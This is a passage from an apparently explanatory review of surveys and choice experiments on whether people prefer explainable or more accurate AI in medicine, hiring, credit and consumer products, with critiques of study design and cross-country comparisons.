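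Nussberger and colleagues also express these effects as Cohen's d, which compares a difference with how much the answers vary. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. They calculate that the stakes effect fell from 0.12 to 0.06, which they call "extremely small". Their figures are probably too low, because the other statistics they report imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 in both studies, and dividing the shifts by that gives roughly 0.3 and 0.2. By either calculation, a good part of the original effect depended on people seeing the versions side by side. In a further experiment, where the descriptions didn't mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, the stakes effect was still detectable but the scarcity effect was not.

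People may find it hard to judge stakes without something to compare them with. A respondent who reads only about a deadly flu has to imagine a mild one. Any survey that shows each person a single case may therefore find little sensitivity to stakes, even among people who would respond strongly to a comparison.

The researchers acknowledge that their wording may also have inflated people's preference for accuracy, because they told participants that the more accurate an AI is, "the fewer mistakes it makes". A mistake is easy to picture, especially one that leaves somebody without a vaccine. They defined explainability only as being able to understand how the AI arrives at its decision, and didn't mention what might go wrong without it, such as a biased rule going unnoticed for years.

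A bigger problem is the slider itself, because one end stands for a system that is "not at all accurate". No hospital would consider such a system, and a complete explanation of a worthless decision isn't much use to a patient. Almost anyone would avoid that end, which pulls the average towards accuracy. An answer near the middle, taken literally, means accepting a system that is only about half accurate, and few participants are likely to have meant that. They probably used the slider to show which quality they cared about more in general. If so, we can't learn much from their answers about how much accuracy they would give up. Someone who would gladly take a readable model that is right 93% of the time over an opaque one that is right 95% of the time had no obvious place to put the marker.

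The end points were the same in every version, so they can't by themselves explain why high stakes moved people towards accuracy. But they could have exaggerated the effect, because a completely inaccurate system is much more alarming when the flu is deadly.

### Choosing among three systems

In a 2025 study at Saarland University in Germany, Hunsicker and colleagues gave participants the same three options as the British juries instead of a slider. The options ranged from a transparent system that is right 75% of the time to an opaque one that is right 95% of the time. About two-thirds of the participants were in the UK. Each participant chose a system for only one purpose: diagnosing an eye disease from scans, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers will repay, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

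Across all four purposes, the average choice was almost exactly the middle system. People leaned more towards accuracy in medicine, where the odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.9 times those in hiring or credit and 1.7 times those in criminal justice. Hunsicker and colleagues' model of the choices implies that about 43% of people picked the opaque system for the eye disease and around 30% for each of the other purposes.

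The difference between medicine and other fields also appears among people who each saw a single case and heard no witnesses, but it is much smaller than among the jurors, who nearly all chose the opaque system in medicine. One reason may be that a slowly developing eye disease seems less urgent than a stroke. Another may be that the jurors compared several cases over two days, which would have made the differences between the cases stand out, as in the first slider study.

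The researchers chose all four purposes because they are high-stakes. The higher stakes of medicine may still be part of the reason, but a wrong decision about a job, a loan or a place in rehabilitation can also change someone's life. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people don't expect to understand a medical explanation or be able to act on it. Nussberger and colleagues found tentative support for this idea, as participants tended to favour accuracy over explanation when they thought a decision required a lot of human expertise.

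The Saarland study also partly tests the worry about "mistakes". Half the participants read that the systems were right in 75%, 85% or 95% of cases, and half read that they were wrong in 25%, 15% or 5%. Reading about errors should have pushed people towards the most accurate system. The difference was in that direction, but small enough to be chance. This is reassuring, though the results are also compatible with a moderate effect. Those who read about accuracy rated the competence of the system they had chosen, and their trust in it, almost 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale.

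Participants were choosing on behalf of an organisation, which few of them are likely to have done at work. Imagining themselves as the patient whose eyes the system was examining might not have changed their answers. In an exploratory experiment by Nussberger and colleagues, people who imagined being the patient valued explanations about as much as people who imagined being responsible for the decision. But the researchers asked how important explanations were, so the result may not carry over to a choice between systems.

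### When accuracy is equal

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied what people want when an explanation doesn't reduce accuracy. For each of sixteen tasks, they asked 150 Americans to choose among three equally accurate kinds of AI or say they had no preference. The first kind couldn't accurately explain how it had reached its output. The second could, but its reasoning might seem foreign to a human. The third could too, and it reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would.

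A clear majority wanted the third kind, with human-like reasoning, for five of the tasks, including advising on a moral dilemma, deciding on bail, choosing targets for a military missile and deciding which patients get scarce medical resources such as kidneys. Almost all the British jurors had given up explanations for accuracy in the kidney case. The two results are consistent if people want to know how an AI allocates kidneys but want it to be right even more.

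For fixing software, judging investment risk and spotting card fraud, people leaned towards the AI with unfamiliar but openly stated reasoning. They were least likely to have a preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. So even when people give up nothing to get an explanation, not everyone wants one for every task.

The survey provides limited evidence about explanations, because the second and third kinds of AI both explained themselves accurately. Someone who preferred the third to the second was choosing familiar reasoning, and may also have been influenced by the flattering description of it. When Keswani and colleagues asked people to describe situations in which they would want human-like reasoning, one participant wrote of "any and all scenarios where I care about the why along with the what". Another wanted it for situations that call for empathy,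 compassion and romance, which has little to do with explaining a decision. The survey is also a small pilot in a paper that argues AI should reason more like its users.

Another part of the survey tests the idea behind the flu example. Participants thought of their own low-stakes uses of AI, mostly films and restaurants, and high-stakes uses, mostly medicine. They then rated how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI in each case. High stakes raised the rating for accuracy and reliability by 0.65 points and for a clear explanation by 0.80.

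Both ratings therefore rose with the stakes, as the example requires, but accuracy did not rise faster. The more likely reason is that the rating scale has a maximum, though the example could also be wrong. Someone who rates accuracy near the maximum for a restaurant recommendation can't rate it much higher for surgery, even if she cares about it far more. In the same survey, most participants called accuracy essential for two life-and-death decisions. A rating scale is therefore a poor way to find out which of two very important things people would sacrifice.

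### Personal relevance and the individual

Stakes for society and stakes for oneself may also have different effects. Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025), in *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, asked 215 people in Germany to imagine an AI that checks their skin for cancer, one that sets the price of their car insurance and one that selects posts for their social media feed. Participants rated understanding how the AI decides on a scale from 0 to 10, with averages of 7.56 for insurance, 7.31 for cancer and 6.20 for social media.

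Demand for explanations was lowest for social media, as one would expect. But people wanted to understand an insurance price at least as much as a cancer diagnosis, so demand doesn't depend only on the size of the possible harm. Drivers may feel able to judge whether the reasons for a price are fair, and they can dispute the price or switch insurers. The jurors reasoned similarly when they said explanations would be of limited use to patients.

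*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) reports on 698 Americans who each read about one of six situations, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation. People who read about the loan or a worrying diagnosis were more motivated to look into the decision than those who read about films. But people in the medical situations also felt less able to make sense of the information. High stakes can make people want to understand a decision but doubt that they could, which may be one reason they settle for accuracy in medicine.

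The participants also ranked six types of explanation. Overall they preferred one that covered every factor. In the loan case they liked this type less, and preferred to hear what would have changed the outcome or how they differed from someone who got a loan. Everyone in this study received explanations, so it shows which kind people prefer, not how much they want one.

People also differ within the same situation. In the Saarland study, each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in AI systems nearly tripled the odds of choosing a more accurate system. (The published odds ratio is 2.15, but the underlying coefficient gives 2.9, which also fits the confidence interval.) People who enjoy exploring how technology works tended to choose transparency instead. However, Hunsicker and colleagues measured both traits after the choice, so some participants may have described themselves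 as trusting because they had just picked an opaque system.

Cognitive ability seems to matter less. Liebherr and colleagues expected people with better working memory to want more explanation, because they could handle more information. But participants' scores on a test of memory for the positions of numbers on a grid were unrelated to how much they wanted to understand any of the three systems. People who thought of themselves as intellectual wanted slightly more explanation, but only for insurance. Ahn and Alikhani likewise found only weak links between people's decision-making style and their motivation to investigate a decision.

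Older Germans wanted explanations less than younger ones did, though Liebherr and colleagues mention this only in passing and don't give a figure. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that older people in Britain care more about explanations. It fits better with the other reading of the British polls, that older people mainly object to letting a computer decide.

These differences between people are fairly consistent from one situation to another. Germans who wanted to understand their insurance price also tended to want to understand the cancer diagnosis and the social media feed, with correlations between the three ratings of 0.31 to 0.45. Some of this may only reflect a habit of giving high or low ratings. But some people probably do want explanations more than others, and memory tests and questions about intellect explain little of the difference.

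## Choice experiments that weigh explanation against other features

The sliders and the three-system choices compare explanation only with accuracy. A hospital buying a diagnostic system must also decide whether a doctor has the final say and whether anyone tests the system for bias. A patient may want an explanation mainly because she assumes no doctor will be involved. Choice experiments let researchers measure how people weigh all of these features together.

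### How a choice experiment works

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, ran a choice experiment with 1,027 Danish adults. They first used two focus groups to pick six features of hospital AI that seemed to affect people's views. Each feature had two or three levels. For example, performance could be "equally good" as a physician's, "somewhat better" or "significantly better".

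Each respondent went through twelve screens. Each screen described three systems with different mixes of feature levels, and the respondent picked the one they would prefer for their own diagnosis or treatment, or answered "None of these". The researchers varied the features independently, so an explained system was no more likely than an unexplained one to come with a responsible physician. If people keep picking explained systems, the explanation itself must be attracting them. Researchers can therefore infer how important explanations are from people's choices, without asking them directly.

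The analysis assumes that each level has a value to the respondent, called its part-worth. The value of a whole system is the sum of its part-worths, as *ConjointNet* (2025) sets out. People don't always pick the system with the highest total, because they misread a line or think of something the researchers left out. The usual way to allow for this is the logit model, in which the chance of choosing system A over system B depends on the difference between their totals:

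P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(total of A − total of B))

If the part-worths of systems A and B add up to the same total, each system gets half the choices. If A's total is higher by 1, A gets 73% of the choices, and if it is higher by 2, A gets 88%. Software finds the part-worths that best fit the choices people made. Twelve choices are too few to estimate one person's part-worths reliably, so the Danish analysts used a method that also draws on everyone else's answers. The published figures are averages over the sample.

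Researchers usually summarize these figures as one percentage per feature, called its relative importance. *Attributes in stated preference elicitation studies on colorectal cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes the standard calculation, which divides a feature's range (its highest part-worth minus its lowest) by the sum of the ranges of all the features.

### What the Danish respondents preferred

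| Feature | Levels and part-worths | Published weight | Weight by the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | Physician 1.900; system −1.900 | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision 1.106; less explainable −0.270; none −0.836 | 27.3% | 24.6% |
| Discrimination | Tested for bias 0.602; not tested −0.602 | 14.8% | 15.2% |
| Performance against a physician | Significantly better 0.267; somewhat better 0.052; equally good −0.319 | 6.6% | 7.4% |
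| Type of decision | Diagnosis 0.123; treatment planning −0.123 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe only 0.060; any severity −0.060 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The published weights match each feature's highest part-worth divided by the sum of these values across the six features. This differs from the standard method and slightly favours explanation. Under the standard method, explanation is about 3.3 times as important as performance, rather than 4.1 times, and the order of the features stays the same.

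The part-worths also let us compare particular systems. Suppose one system explains its decisions and performs as well as a physician, while another gives no explanation but performs significantly better than a physician. On these two features, the first scores 1.106 − 0.319 = 0.787 and the second scores −0.836 + 0.267 = −0.569. If the systems are otherwise the same, the first leads by 1.356, and respondents would choose it about 80% of the time under the logit model.

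That figure is only illustrative, because it treats the whole sample as one average Dane. When people differ, averaging their part-worths before calculating the result usually makes it more one-sided than their actual choices would be.

The result changes if the explanation is worse than a physician's. A system that is "not as explainable" and equally good scores −0.589, almost the same as the −0.569 for the unexplained but significantly better one, so the model predicts a nearly even split between them. Most of the value of explanation in this survey came from improving it from "not as explainable" to a physician's standard. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what kind of explanation people had in mind. Some may have pictured a doctor who answers questions, which a list of the factors behind a score would not replace.

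Responsibility for the decision mattered more than either. An unexplained system with a physician responsible for the decision would be chosen about 87% of the time over an explained system that was itself responsible. Respondents evidently cared about explanations but would give one up to keep a doctor in charge. The Danish design separates these two wishes, which the British poll question about human decisions combined.

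The weight of explanation had no statistically significant relationship with anything else the researchers measured, including age, education, chronic illness, trust in doctors and hopes for AI. Performance mattered more to younger, more educated and more hopeful people. The weight of performance was 0.659 in the most educated group and 0.179 in the least educated, both well below the average of 1.106 for explanation. Age made no detectable difference to the weight of physician responsibility either, whereas older people in the British polls were keener for humans to make decisions. The Danish survey asked about a specific field, as the Ipsos question about NHS triage did, and the age gap disappeared.

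### Why performance counted for so little

Ploug and colleagues included no system that performed worse than a physician, because they thought no hospital would adopt one. They acknowledge that such an option would probably have made performance weigh more in respondents' choices. The options for explanation went down to none, so the survey compared the full range of explanation with only the top part of the range of performance.

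A feature's relative importance depends on which levels, or values, of each feature the researchers choose to offer. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on the method, gives the example of star ratings for an app that helps people stop smoking. Hardly anyone cares whether the rating is 4.7 or 4.8, but many would care about the difference between 4 and 4.8. A researcher who offered only 4.7 and 4.8 might conclude that ratings don't matter.

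The range of levels tested can greatly change a feature's weight. In a Chinese experiment, *Patients' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Applications Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis*, Liu, Tsang and colleagues (2021) had 428 people choose between ways of getting a diagnosis, with accuracy ranging from 60% to 100%. Accuracy had the greatest weight, at 39%, followed by cost at 22%. By our recalculation from the part-worths, accuracy's weight would have been 14% if it had ranged only from 90% to 100% and people had valued each level the same. It would have ranked fourth, behind cost, waiting time and whether a clinician, an AI or both made the diagnosis.

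Explanation was not one of the features in that experiment, so its 39% for accuracy can't show that Chinese patients prefer accuracy to explanation.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) included the level that the Danish researchers left out. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph, and to choose between clinic visits shown in pairs. They reported average marginal component effects rather than part-worths. These effects measure how much each level changed the chance that people would choose a visit, averaged over all the other features.

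People were 19 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that performed about as well as a general practitioner than one that performed worse, and 33 points more likely to choose one that performed better than a specialist. Having a clinician present added 18 points. Performance therefore had the largest effect, but more than half of that effect came from the step from "worse than a general practitioner" to "about the same". Without the worst level, the effect of performance would have been only 13 points, smaller than the effect of having a clinician present.

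Bracic and colleagues didn't vary explanation either, but they did vary some of the evidence that a system works, which our refused loan applicant might have found more useful than reasons. Approval by the US drug and device regulator and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group, each added 11 points.

The wording of the Danish study probably also reduced the weight respondents gave to performance. "Significantly better" could mean one extra correct diagnosis in a hundred, or twenty extra. Ploug and colleagues used words instead of percentages because they thought figures would be hard to understand and would suggest a false precision. That worry is reasonable, but the wording left respondents to guess how many patients a better system would help.

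Features with more levels also tend to look more important. But explanation and performance each had three levels in the Danish survey, so this can't account for the gap between them.

Ploug and colleagues mention a study of industry experts choosing AI for aircraft turbine maintenance, in which performance had 61% of the weight and explainability 20%. These figures don't necessarily show the opposite preference to the Danish results, because only three features shared the weight and a different range of performance could change the ranking. The Danish results show only that, among systems that perform at least as well as a physician, people cared more about getting a good explanation than about further, unspecified improvements in performance.

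### How much of the conflict with the juries this explains

The British jurors overwhelmingly chose an unexplained system for strokes and kidneys, which appears to be the reverse of the Danish result. This is partly because the jurors' fully explained system did worse than a human expert, while the Danish study included no such system. Danes who chose an explanation gave up only a chance of doing better than a doctor.

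However, the two studies overlap more closely than this suggests. The jurors' middle option was about as accurate as a human expert and could partly explain itself, roughly matching the Danish levels "equally good" and "not as explainable". The Danish part-worths predict an even split between such a system and an unexplained one that is significantly better, but the jurors were far from evenly split.

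So the missing bottom level can't be the only reason. The jurors also had exact accuracy figures and considered particular illnesses. The Danes read that AI systems sometimes make errors or treat patients unfairly, and saw a line about responsibility on every screen.

Other evidence suggests that accuracy figures do affect people's reactions. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, cite a survey by Benda and colleagues in which 58% of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable system that was more than 98% accurate, and 77% with one that was 90% accurate. Hekler and Buettner interpret this as showing that patients put explanation first even when it means less accuracy. But people who are uncomfortable with an unexplainable system may still prefer it to a less accurate explainable one, and discomfort was 19 percentage points lower at the higher accuracy.

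### Skin cancer and the limits of adding things up

Hekler and Buettner also contrast the jury votes with a German survey of dermatology patients and dermatologists, which Hekler co-wrote. The patients gave more weight to explainability (26.6%) than to diagnostic accuracy (20.6%). The reviewers conclude that preferences depend heavily on context. That may be true, but both results come from medicine, and the survey's design explains some of the difference.

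The survey covered 178 patients and 115 dermatologists. In the options it offered, the AI could be worse than, equal to or better than the average dermatologist at diagnosing skin cancer. This range was wider than in Denmark, which may be one reason accuracy had about three times as much weight, although the other features also differed.

Explainability had five levels and accuracy had three, which may have raised explainability's weight. At the lowest level of explainability, the AI gave no reasons for individual assessments, and a clinical trial had failed to show that it focused on biologically relevant structures in the skin. A patient might avoid such a system because she wants reasons for her own diagnosis, or because she fears that it looks at the wrong part of the picture. Another level also lacked individual reasons but included reassuring trial evidence, so the part-worths for each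 level could help to separate these motives, which the overall weight can't do.

The 26.6% figure may understate how much patients wanted to understand the AI, because the survey had a separate feature for who could follow its assessment. The options were the physician and the patient, the physician alone, or nobody. Patients preferred systems that both they and the physician could follow.

The order was reversed among dermatologists, with 33% for accuracy and 20% for explainability. Patients who had used AI before leaned further towards explanation than patients as a whole, with 29.5% for explainability and 16.0% for accuracy. Many respondents had previously had melanoma, so their views may differ from those of people who have never had skin cancer.

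The survey also let people reject a level of a feature as unacceptable. Among patients, 42% found a system unacceptable if neither they nor the dermatologist could follow the assessment, and 37% found it unacceptable if it didn't explain individual assessments. The margins of error are about seven or eight percentage points.

These refusals don't fit an additive model of part-worths, which assumes that enough extra accuracy can always make up for a missing explanation. An average combines people who would refuse an unexplained system at any level of accuracy with people who would gladly switch to one for a small gain, so it may describe neither group. But refusing a system in a survey has no consequences for the respondent. A patient who rules out opaque systems on a questionnaire might reconsider if the alternative were a higher chance of a missed melanoma, as almost all the jurors did when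 they pictured a stroke.

### Hiring, with the error rate stated

Most of these experiments are about health, but one on hiring includes a numerical error rate, an explanation and a human decision-maker. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between two systems that might judge their applications. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

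| Change to the system | Added chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews the application again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
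| Applicants get a "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

An explanation mattered less than half as much to applicants as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. If the effects add up, applicants would choose an unexplained system with a 10% error rate over an explained one with a 30% error rate about two-thirds of the time. But cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% had an effect of only about 14 points, little more than that of the explanation. A study that tested only those two rates could have reported that applicants care about explanations almost as much as about accuracy.

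By the same arithmetic, respondents valued an explanation about as much as nine fewer wrongful rejections per hundred qualified applicants. Wang and colleagues caution against treating such comparisons as exchange rates, because the figures average over people with different preferences. The estimate is still more useful than an importance weight, because an employer can compare it with the difference in wrongful rejections between two systems. If a readable model would wrongly reject only one more qualified applicant in a hundred, these results suggest many job seekers would accept it in return for a real explanation.

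Job seekers seem to have favoured accuracy more than the British jurors did, only a quarter of whom chose the most accurate system for recruitment. The jurors doubted that anyone could measure accuracy in hiring. Wang and colleagues instead described the mistake that would hurt the respondent most, a wrongful rejection, and asked people to choose a system that would judge them personally. Both design choices could have made accuracy matter more to respondents.

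The experiment also tests whether people want explanations in order to catch mistakes. If they do, they should value an explanation more as the error rate rises. Its value rose by only 1 percentage point between the lowest and highest error rates, and the confidence interval excludes a rise of more than about 3 points. Nussberger and colleagues had found a similar result with ratings, but the job seekers in this experiment had to choose between systems, so inattention to a slider is less likely to account for the result.

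The right to a second human review didn't gain value either, even though it can directly reverse a mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest that applicants value such procedures partly for their own sake, because they show respect. They acknowledge that applicants may also doubt that a review works at a company that makes so many errors, or assume that a system with a review makes fewer final errors than the stated rate. Explanations may not have gained value because applicants don't expect them to get a wrong decision changed.

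In one version, the AI screened applicants first and a human decided only among those who passed. This version was nearly as popular as one in which a human made every decision, even though the human would never see an applicant whom the AI wrongly rejected. That makes respect, or perhaps habit, a more plausible reason. Many respondents may not have noticed the difference between the two versions.

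Respondents could take "meaningful explanation" to mean whatever explanation they would most like, without having to spend time reading it. Real explanations would probably disappoint some of them. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), a choice experiment, found that users tolerated some complexity but disliked counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision, unless the outcome was bad, such as a refused loan. Ahn and Alikhani's participants showed a similar shift when they read about loans. Counterfactual explanations may therefore suit rejected job applicants.

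### When respondents don't believe the figures

Choice experiments rely on people accepting the descriptions they read, but research on bail and bank loans suggests that they don't always. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked roughly 9,000 Americans to choose between decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic. The descriptions gave the rate of crime or loan default that followed each decision-maker's decisions, and how often each wrongly turned down white and minority defendants or applicants.

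People preferred humans to algorithms on average, even when the stated performance was the same. This was mainly because a sizeable share believed that humans do better in the real world. A roughly equal share believed the opposite and tended to prefer the algorithm, though a little less strongly. Both groups wanted much the same performance from whoever made the decision.

Bansak and Paulson's finding raises a problem for every experiment that varies explanation, though theirs didn't. A job seeker who reads that two systems both wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants may still suspect that the opaque one is worse. If she chooses the explained system for that reason, the researchers will count her choice as a preference for explanation, even though part of it is a preference for accuracy. The British jurors who didn't believe the 95% figure for criminal justice had the same thought. Researchers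 could check for this by asking people after each choice how many mistakes they really expect each system to make.

### What people would pay

Explanations can also cost money. In *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI*, König, Wurster and Siewert (2022) had more than 1,000 people in Germany choose between personal AI assistants. Respondents valued explainable assistants but hardly cared about energy efficiency. Even minor costs cancelled out the value of the explanation.

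When price is one of the features, researchers can convert part-worths into money. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an explanation adds 0.4 to an assistant's total and each extra euro a month subtracts 0.2. The explanation is then worth €2 a month, because a €2 increase in price would cancel out the 0.4. Unlike an importance weight, this figure doesn't shrink just because the researchers added another feature or widened the range of a different one.

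Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) describes a similar experiment with 833 Japanese adults. Transparency had the greatest effect on their choices, ahead of performance, which the researchers described in terms of user satisfaction. Yet the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, said that cost was also a strong factor and that transparency was a secondary concern for many consumers. A feature can have the largest average effect even if most people care more about something else and wouldn't pay much for it.

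Both experiments cover products that people buy for themselves and can stop using. A summary from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) concludes from the German results that consumer demand will hardly bring about explainable AI and that regulation is needed. This is a fair inference about personal assistants, if one thinks they ought to be explainable. But the amount people would pay for an assistant that provides explanations is a poor guide to what they would pay to have a diagnosis or job rejection explained, where they have more to lose and usually can't choose the system.

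## Differences between countries and cultures

Most choice experiments on AI cover a single country, so differences between Danish and Chinese results, for example, may come from the questions as well as the people. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 such studies in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*. They used each feature's weight only to describe preferences within its own study, because the features and statistical models differ too much between studies. Researchers have to ask the same question in several countries to find out whether preferences differ between them.

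### One question in 43 countries

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Between February and November 2023, hospital staff handed out a questionnaire in 26 languages or left it in places such as waiting rooms. About half the patients were in radiology departments.

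One question asked patients to choose between two hypothetical AI diagnostic systems. The first had "a high degree of accuracy" and a "clearly comprehensible" decision path, while the second had "a higher accuracy" but a decision path that was not comprehensible. Of the 12,563 patients who answered, 70.2% chose the explainable system.

| Region | Patients who answered | Chose the explainable system |
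|---|---|---|
| South America | 1,294 | 80.8% |
| North America | 2,123 | 80.3% |
| Australia | 207 | 73.4% |
| Africa | 721 | 72.1% |
| Europe | 4,887 | 67.6% |
| Asia | 3,331 | 62.8% |

Busch and colleagues interpret these answers as "a global desire for transparency", even if it slightly reduces accuracy. But patients weren't told that the loss of accuracy would be slight, so they had to guess its size, as respondents to the British polls did. If Asian patients tended to imagine a larger loss than South American patients did, that alone could explain why fewer of them chose the explainable system.

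The researchers also compare their 70% with an earlier US survey, in which only 42% of patients were uncomfortable with a highly accurate AI diagnosis that came without an explanation. But the earlier survey measured discomfort with one system, while the new one asked respondents to choose between two. The North American figure in the new survey is also the second highest of the six.

Patients in the Global North and the Global South chose the explainable system at almost the same rate (70.6% and 69.4%), but the rate varied widely within the South. It was 78% in Africa and South America combined, and the published counts imply 63% for the rest of the Global South, which must be mostly Asian hospitals. Wealth alone therefore doesn't explain the regional differences.

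### Why the regional figures say little about culture

The survey covered fewer than two hospitals per country on average, so a difference between Japanese and Brazilian patients could simply reflect which hospitals took part. Patients at the same hospital tended to answer alike. Busch and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.22, which means that about 22% of the variation in answers was between hospitals. They say this ruled out meaningful comparisons between countries.

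By a rough calculation, if the correlation of 0.22 applies to the question about explanation, 170 patients from one hospital provide about as much information as four or five patients picked independently. The whole survey is then equivalent to about 330 independent patients, and the margin of error around the 70.2% is about five percentage points instead of less than one. For a region with ten hospitals, the margin would be about 13 points. The 18-point gap between Asia and South America might still be too large for sampling error to explain, but the smaller gaps in the middle of the table would not be.

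The patients were also a convenience sample, made up of whoever was there, agreed to take part and could fill in the form without help. The African patients were younger than the European patients (median age 32 versus 55) and more likely to have a university degree (55% versus 36%). These differences probably don't explain the regional results, because the preference for explainable AI varied little with age, education or the other characteristics the survey recorded. But the results could still reflect differences it didn't record, such as whether the hospital was public or private, or non-response, since 15% of the European patients skipped the question and only 1% of the African patients did.

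Even the names of the regions can be misleading. The study's Australian authors all work in Melbourne, so the "Australia" patients probably all came from that city. Its authors also include doctors at two hospitals in Mexico City, so "North America" probably includes Mexico. The figures for North and South America may be nearly identical partly because both groups include Latin American patients.

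### Beliefs and duties

Psychological research gives a reason to expect cultural differences, though mainly in the kind of explanation people want. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) draws on studies of how people explain one another's behaviour. Psychologists have found that Americans tend to cite a person's beliefs, desires and character, for example by saying that a man robbed a bank because he was greedy. People in India, South Korea, China and Saudi Arabia more often cite the situation, social roles and duties, for example by saying that the man was poor, or that a nurse helped a patient because that is a nurse's job.

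Peters and Carman call these internalist and externalist explanations, and they argue that AI explanations are mostly internalist. In one of their examples, an app recommends an exercise to a student and explains, "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" An externalist explanation would be that the exercise had suited most other users at the same level. They suspect that many people in collectivist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as bound up with others, would find the internalist version unsatisfying and trust it less.

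An internalist explanation for the refused loan applicant would be that the system considered her likely to default because of her debts and late payments. An externalist one might be that the bank has a duty not to lend to anyone whose chance of default is 15% or more.

In some of the studies they cite, Korean participants wanted more information about the context than Americans did when explaining someone's behaviour. Malaysians preferred more detailed explanations of ambiguous situations, while Americans preferred simpler ones. These findings are hard to reconcile with the patient survey, in which Asian patients were the least likely to choose the explainable system. They could both be right if those patients didn't see a "comprehensible decision path" as the kind of explanation they would value, or if they wanted detail but wanted accuracy more.

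The argument is weakest where it extends from explanations of people to explanations of machines. Someone who blames a robbery on poverty may think about a credit score quite differently. The two categories also fit AI explanations loosely. Peters and Carman count a list of the factors behind a score as internalist because it describes what happened inside the model, but the factors themselves, such as the applicant's debts, are facts about her circumstances. Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people in different cultures respond differently to the two kinds of AI explanation. They also warn against treating everyone in a country as alike.

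### Who takes part in the research

Peters and Carman reviewed 206 studies, published between 2012 and July 2022, that asked people about explanations of AI decisions. In 193 of them (94%), they found no sign that the researchers had considered whether culture might affect the results. Only seven studies tested explanations that cited things like social rules or context.

Almost half the studies didn't report which country or region their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 had participants only from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. Eleven had mixed samples, and nine had no participants from WEIRD countries. The US appeared in 53 studies, China in five and India in four. One study listed Africa without naming a country.

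Peters and Carman found that 75 of these 107 studies still drew at least one conclusion about people in general, though their samples were no more diverse than those of the other studies. A single sentence such as "users prefer explanations about policy" was enough for a study to count. Literature reviews mostly missed the problem, since 28 of 34 reviews of such studies didn't mention cultural differences at all.

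Peters and Carman searched only for papers in English, so they may have missed much Chinese research. Their search also ended before ChatGPT came out. Coverage seems to have widened since then but is still patchy. A newer review by Zhang and colleagues, which runs to March 2026, includes 27 choice experiments on health AI. Seven come from China and one each from South Korea, Singapore, Ghana and South Africa. None comes from India or Latin America, although this review also left out papers that weren't in English.

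Some research from China suggests that people there want to understand what an AI tells them. In *Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China*, a choice experiment, respondents strongly preferred advice specific to their symptoms and wanted it in plain language. However, they were choosing how an AI should communicate with them, and understanding advice about a medicine is different from knowing how the system arrived at it.

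### Experiments in more than one country

Few experiments have compared countries directly. In *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, Said, Kang and Potinteu tested ExplainitAI, a chatbot based on GPT-4, with 297 people in Germany and South Korea. They varied the topic and one aspect of explainability, "contextual information". Korean participants trusted the chatbot more than German participants did, had a better experience with it and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. Participants trusted the chatbot less on contested subjects such as migration than on health or entertainment.

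The effect of the added context also depended on the combination of country and topic, which is hard to estimate precisely with about 150 people per country. The experiment measured what people thought of a chatbot, but not how much they wanted an explanation or what they would give up for one, so we can't tell from the Koreans' greater trust whether they would accept an opaque system more readily.

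*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that few studies compare what people in different cultures want from AI, and uses studies of attitudes and trust as a partial substitute. Those studies find large national differences. For example, *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of how people perceive chatbots, found that raters in India and Nigeria trusted them more than raters in the US did. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the other characteristics they had measured.

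### Other reasons why countries might differ

If demand for explanations does vary between countries, culture and trust in institutions are both possible reasons. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, analysed surveys from 47 countries and found that people in less democratic countries accept and trust AI more. They suggest that people who live with opaque official decisions may get used to them and ask for fewer explanations. The link with democracy remained when they controlled for individualism, so differences between individualist and collectivist cultures don't seem to explain it.

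However, the surveys measured acceptance and trust, not demand for explanations, and higher trust doesn't always come with lower demand. In the patient survey, 55% of Asian patients said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, compared with 45% in North America and 36% in Europe. Yet North American patients chose the explainable system more often than European patients did, by 80% to 68%.

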